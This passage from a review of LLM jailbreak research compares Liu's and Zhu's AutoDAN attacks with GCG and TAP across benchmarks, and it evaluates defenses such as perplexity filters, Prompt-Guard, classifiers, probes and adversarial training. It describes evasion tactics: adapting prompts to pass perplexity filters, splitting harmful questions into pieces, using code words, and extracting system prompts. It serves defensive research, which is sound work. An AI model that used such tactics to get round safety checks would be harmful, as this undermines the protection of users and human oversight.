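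The evidence linking Zhu's AutoDAN to these explanations is only suggestive. The researchers present selected examples and don't say how common each strategy was. They also didn't test whether removing an element such as a fictional setting would make a prompt fail. The program may not have discovered the strategies independently, because Vicuna was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, which may have included handwritten jailbreaks, and its predictions of what text would read naturally guided the choice of every token.

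Many of the published examples are only partly readable. They are grammatical from one phrase to the next but wander as a whole, with stray notes or references to earlier answers that don't exist. Text can have low perplexity without being coherent, because low perplexity only requires each token to follow plausibly from the ones before it.

The method can also be used for other goals. With a different target response, its prompts got Vicuna-7B to reveal its hidden system prompt in 95.6% of tests, compared with 2% for simply asking.

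### Comparison with genetic search

Zhu and colleagues concede that genetic methods, including Liu's AutoDAN, can jailbreak Llama-2 at high rates with readable prompts, which their own method struggles to do. Both groups attacked the model without a system prompt. When GPT-4 judged the replies, Liu's AutoDAN succeeded on 65.6% of the requests it had built prompts for, and Zhu's on 30.8%. The gap may be smaller when an attacker reuses a prompt on other requests. Liu's reused prompts succeeded 28% of the time, judged by the absence of refusal phrases, and Zhu's 35%, judged by GPT-4. These two rates are only loosely comparable because the requests and scoring differed.

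Zhu and colleagues point out that the genetic methods need handwritten jailbreaks to work well, whereas theirs can start from nothing. They also expect their prompts to be more varied, because a genetic search mostly recombines and rewords the prompts it starts with, but they didn't measure this for either method.

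## How the two attacks fared in later tests and against other defenses

Several groups have since tested Liu's AutoDAN alongside other attacks. It still works well on weakly protected models, but on Meta's better-protected Llama models its attack success rate (ASR) has ranged from under 1% to 76%. None of these comparisons included Zhu's AutoDAN, so most evidence about that method still comes from its own paper.

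### HarmBench

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defenses. Of its 400 text requests, half resemble those in AdvBench, a quarter refer to a supplied passage, and the rest ask for copyrighted text.

The researchers trained a version of Llama 2 to judge most replies, rather than searching them for refusal phrases. This classifier counted an attack as successful if the target model performed the harmful task or clearly tried to, so faulty code still counted. When tested on harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request, the classifier judged 98% correctly, compared with only 28% for the refusal-phrase test.

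| Model | Liu's AutoDAN | GCG | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66.0% | 65.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 47.3% | 59.2% | 13.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.5% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 2.8% | 37.5% | 2.8% |

Across the open models, Liu's AutoDAN had an average success rate of 52.7% and GCG 54.3%. The copyright requests lowered both averages because they rarely succeeded under any attack. On the 200 requests most like those in AdvBench, Liu's AutoDAN reached 89.5% on Vicuna.

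In HarmBench's tests on Llama-2-7B, Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN did no better than making the harmful request directly, although they had reported a 60.8% success rate. HarmBench reworded the prompts with Mixtral, an open model, instead of GPT-4. That probably explains only part of the gap, because even the weakest version in Liu's tests, which used no GPT-4 rewording, succeeded 27.3% of the time. Stricter scoring doesn't fully explain it either, since GPT-4 judged 65.6% of the attacks in Liu's tests successful.

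The system prompt may matter more. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* gave every model Llama 2's safety instructions, and Liu's AutoDAN succeeded for only 1% of requests on Llama-2-7B. The paper also used HarmBench's version of the attack, so its test doesn't isolate the effect of those instructions. The code version may matter too. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that AutoDAN's code changed significantly after the study's tests.

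Mazeika and colleagues concluded that no attack or defense was uniformly effective. Each attack did poorly on at least one model, and no model resisted all of the attacks.

### Recognizing the pattern of a jailbreak

Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks against eight defenses in *JailbreakRadar* (ACL 2025), which expands their *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024). They ran Liu's AutoDAN on five open models and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the replies.

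Without a defense, AutoDAN's success rate averaged 70%, but the same models answered about 40% of the questions with no attack. The 160 questions included milder subjects, such as political activities and adult content, which models often answer questions about. On Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN's success rate was 50%, only 11 percentage points above the rate for plain questions.

The table compares Liu's AutoDAN with GCG and with TAP, an attack in which one language model repeatedly revises the request without starting from a handwritten jailbreak. The TAP figures cover nine models, while those for the other two attacks cover five.

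| Defense | How it works | Liu's AutoDAN | GCG | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% | 57% | 65% |
| Perplexity filter | Flags improbable text | 70% | 9% | 65% |
| Moderation | Classifies harmful content | 69% | 57% | 65% |
| Self-Reminder | Adds safety instructions to the prompt | 61% | 51% | 59% |
| Llama Guard, three versions | Uses a language model to classify content as safe or unsafe | 36–38% | 17–38% | 38–50% |
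| Erase-and-Check | Deletes parts of the prompt and checks what remains | 1% | 46% | 35% |
| Prompt-Guard | Uses a small classifier trained to detect jailbreaks | 0% | 12% | 59% |
| All eight | – | 0% | 2% | 19% |

The perplexity filter had no measurable effect on Liu's AutoDAN, while Prompt-Guard stopped it completely, along with almost all the other attacks that start from known jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues attribute this to the small set of original prompts these attacks use, which makes the resulting prompts similar to one another and unlike ordinary requests. Rewording a DAN prompt keeps it readable, but a classifier can still recognize the instructions and role-play that DAN prompts share.

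Erase-and-Check probably succeeds for a different reason. Liu's AutoDAN puts long readable text before the harmful request but leaves the request intact, so deleting enough of that text exposes a request that a safety check can recognize. TAP rewrites the request, so deleting words is less likely to expose a plain version.

A familiar jailbreak can make a model more cautious. Llama-3-8B answered 39% of the questions when asked plainly, but none when the researchers added AIM, a popular handwritten jailbreak. Safety training had apparently taught the model to refuse the jailbreak itself, even when it accompanied a question the model would otherwise answer.

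Zhu's AutoDAN might resist such defenses better because it needs no seed prompt. The closest comparison in the study is COLD, another gradient-based attack that works without a seed and passes the perplexity filter. Prompt-Guard reduced COLD's ASR only from 45% to 39%. But COLD barely outperformed plain questions even without Prompt-Guard, so this is weak evidence about Zhu's method.

Prompts built on Vicuna with Liu's method also transferred unevenly to other models. They succeeded for 80% of questions on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, compared with 49% for plain questions. On GPT-4 they succeeded for 34%, slightly below the 38% for plain questions.

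### Protection, false positives and delay

A defense can stop every attack by refusing every prompt, so its false positive rate matters as much as its protection. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured both for 16 defenses. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B with 50 AdvBench requests and judged the replies with GPT-5-mini and manual checks. Without a defense, Liu's AutoDAN succeeded on 76% of requests, the highest rate among the nine attacks tested, while GCG never succeeded.

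False positives were measured on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection designed to include requests that only sound dangerous, so the rates would probably be lower on everyday traffic.

| Defense | ASR of Liu's AutoDAN | Harmless prompts refused | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 8.0% | 14 s |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 0% | 33.2% | 41 s |
| Intention Analysis | 0% | 32.4% | 16 s |
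| PARDEN | 0% | 17.6% | 123 s |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 100% | 14 s |
| SafeProbing | 12% | 6.4% | 16 s |
| JBShield | 20% | 87.6% | 11 s |
| Erase-and-Check | 46% | 46.8% | 19 s |

Intention Analysis has the model identify the purpose of a request before answering. PARDEN prompts the model to repeat its own reply and treats failure as a sign of a jailbreak. Both defenses rely partly on the meaning of the text, and both stopped the attack completely. However, Intention Analysis quadrupled the share of harmless prompts refused, and PARDEN made responses about nine times slower.

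Paraphrasing also stopped all the attacks, whereas 68% had still succeeded in Liu's earlier test of paraphrasing on Vicuna. Besides causing refusals, paraphrasing lowered a combined score for the relevance, quality and helpfulness of replies to harmless prompts from 76% to 47%.

Prompt Guard's perfect score doesn't show that it can recognize attacks, because it also refused every harmless prompt. In the test by Chu and colleagues, most TAP attacks passed it, so the two groups must have used different settings or versions. Erase-and-Check also did much worse than in the earlier test. With only 50 requests, one success changes the ASR by two percentage points, but chance can't explain differences this large.

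Results without a defense vary just as much. On Llama-3.1-8B, Liu's AutoDAN scored 76% in this test, 50% in *JailbreakRadar* and 2% in the n-gram study. The three groups used different requests and judges, and the n-gram study added safety instructions that would make the model harder to attack.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported much lower false positive rates with classifiers trained for one area of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

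Its predecessor used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers could split a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces, or have the model answer in code words that seemed harmless without the question. The newer classifier therefore checks the prompt and reply together as the model writes the reply.

People paid to attack the two systems found 13 serious weaknesses using 695,000 queries to the old design and two using 226,000 queries to the new one. A weakness counted as serious if an attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The number found per query fell by about half, though this estimate is imprecise because the new design had only two cases.

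The new classifier took about 50% more computation to run than the old pair. To reduce this, the researchers used a lighter classifier to screen all exchanges and sent only the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a stronger one. A false alarm at the first stage then uses some extra computation but doesn't block the user.

The first stage of the final version checks the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This reduced the computation to less than a fortieth of the single classifier's. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. In 2023, perplexity filters had wrongly flagged at least 6% of ordinary prompts on average, although on different data.

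In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. These were mainly attacks by people on one subject, so the results don't measure AutoDAN's attack success rate. An intermediate version of the system had also passed its official test, but experts broke it outside that program, using automated tools and considerable effort.

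### Checks on internal representations

The first stage of Anthropic's system is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. In its simplest form it calculates

probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations at one token, w is a set of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no cost. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over several consecutive tokens during training, which keeps one misleading word from triggering a false alarm.

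A probe can detect a harmful request, whether or not the prompt is fluent, if the model represents that request differently from harmless ones. In the researchers' tests, probes and separate text classifiers caught partly different attacks, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

Results from Mia and colleagues suggest that a defense's design matters a great deal. SafeProbing, which tests whether the model recognizes harm while it is generating a reply, cut the ASR of Liu's AutoDAN from 76% to 12% without refusing more harmless prompts. JBShield, which detects and adjusts internal features linked to safety, let 20% of the attacks succeed and refused nearly nine in ten harmless prompts. On another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, it refused about 40% of them, so its false-positive rate varies widely between models.

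These defenses also require access to the model's internals, which a company has for its own model but not for one it rents from another provider. Attackers can try to evade these defenses too, because a prompt can change a model's activations as well as its output.

### Training on attack examples

Early attempts at adversarial training, including the one Liu and colleagues tested, used a fixed set of attack prompts and had little effect. Mazeika and colleagues instead updated the attacks as the model learned. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 GCG prompts. In each round, it improves some of them against the current model, then trains the model to be less likely to begin a compliant answer and more likely to refuse. It also trains on ordinary conversations so that the model stays useful.

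Zephyr-7B has the same base as the R2D2 model but no special safety training. GCG's attack success rate fell from 69.5% on Zephyr to 5.5% on R2D2, and that of Liu's AutoDAN fell from 75.0% to 17.0%. Training on gibberish prompts therefore seems to have helped against readable ones too. It helped much less against TAP, whose rate fell from 66.5% to 60.8%.

Part of the improvement came from teaching the model to refuse at all. Without an attack, Zephyr answered 83% of the standard requests and the R2D2 model answered 1%. The protection was weaker for requests that referred to a supplied passage, where Liu's AutoDAN succeeded 43% of the time. Training took 16 hours on eight data-center processors. The model scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without R2D2, but that test doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

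### The remaining role of perplexity filters

Later work has made perplexity filters cheaper and easier to compare without solving the problem of readable attacks. The filter in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* counts how often pairs of neighboring tokens occur in a collection of about a trillion tokens. It estimates the probability of each token as

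P(token | previous token) = count of the pair / count of the previous token

with a small adjustment for pairs that never occur. The filter calculates perplexity over windows of eight tokens and flags a prompt if any window exceeds 38,276. The calculation is a simple table lookup, and the score doesn't depend on a particular language model.

The researchers set this lenient threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. The filter stopped nearly all standard GCG attacks but had little effect on Liu's AutoDAN. They then adapted each attack to the filter. For GCG, they allowed only replacement tokens that would pass.

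Across ten models, the original GCG averaged 28% without a filter, and the adapted version averaged 24% with one. Liu's AutoDAN fell from 22% to 19%. AutoDAN's large advantage in 2023 depended partly on comparing it with a version of GCG that ignored the filter. A stronger attack based on random search averaged 89% before adapting and still averaged 82% afterward. Jain and colleagues had found it hard to combine low perplexity with a successful attack, but better search methods have since made this possible, at least against a lenient filter.

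A stricter threshold gives more protection. When the filter passed only 95% of ordinary text, even the random-search attack succeeded only about 25% of the time at best on Llama-2-7B. A service using that threshold would wrongly flag about one ordinary prompt in 20.

The filter also works poorly in some languages. It flagged 0.3% of the study's English requests, but 29% of the German translations, 38% of the French and 69% of the Finnish. These requests were harmful, but the filter measures only how common the token pairs are, so it would probably flag many ordinary questions in those languages too.

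Perplexity filters can still serve as a first check that takes little computation, because they block unmodified gibberish attacks and make attackers use more computation. In one test on Llama-2-7B, the random-search attack had a 90% success rate without a filter and 62% against both the n-gram filter and a filter based on a language model. It needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the second filter, so an attacker with limited computation might wrongly conclude that the model was secure.

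### AutoDAN as a baseline in 2026

AutoDAN has become a standard baseline for new attacks and defenses, usually tested on small open models. Papers don't always use the same scoring or describe the same method. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) compared several judges of attacks on Vicuna-7B. Five judges gave AutoDAN a success rate of 50% or 51%, but their figures for GCG ranged from 10% to 91%. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) still scores replies by checking for refusal phrases. It credits AutoDAN to Liu and colleagues but describes a gradient-guided search for suffixes, which fits Zhu's method better.

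Researchers have published successor attacks, including AutoDAN-Turbo (ICLR 2025), AutoDAN-Reasoning (2025) and ForgeDAN (2025), so a defense that resists the 2023 methods may not resist newer ones.

A fixed set of old prompts is an especially weak test, because a developer can block those prompts without making the model much safer. In *HarmBench*, handwritten jailbreaks similar to DAN succeeded 24.5% of the time on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 2.8% of the time on the November version. Yet the November version answered 33.0% of the harmful requests when they were made without a jailbreak, up from 21.3% for the June version.

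A defense's success against one attack is also a poor guide to its success against another. In the tests by Mia and colleagues, a defense that shows the model examples of refusals cut the ASR of another attack, Cipher, from 40% to zero, but it cut the ASR of Liu's AutoDAN only from 76% to 66%. A stronger evaluation runs a new search against the defended model and lets the attacker adapt to the defense, as *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) does in some of its tests.

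The number of attempts also matters. Nguyen and colleagues sent each harmful request 100 times, unchanged and without a jailbreak prompt, with the ordinary amount of randomness in the replies. A model judging the replies found at least one success for half of the requests.
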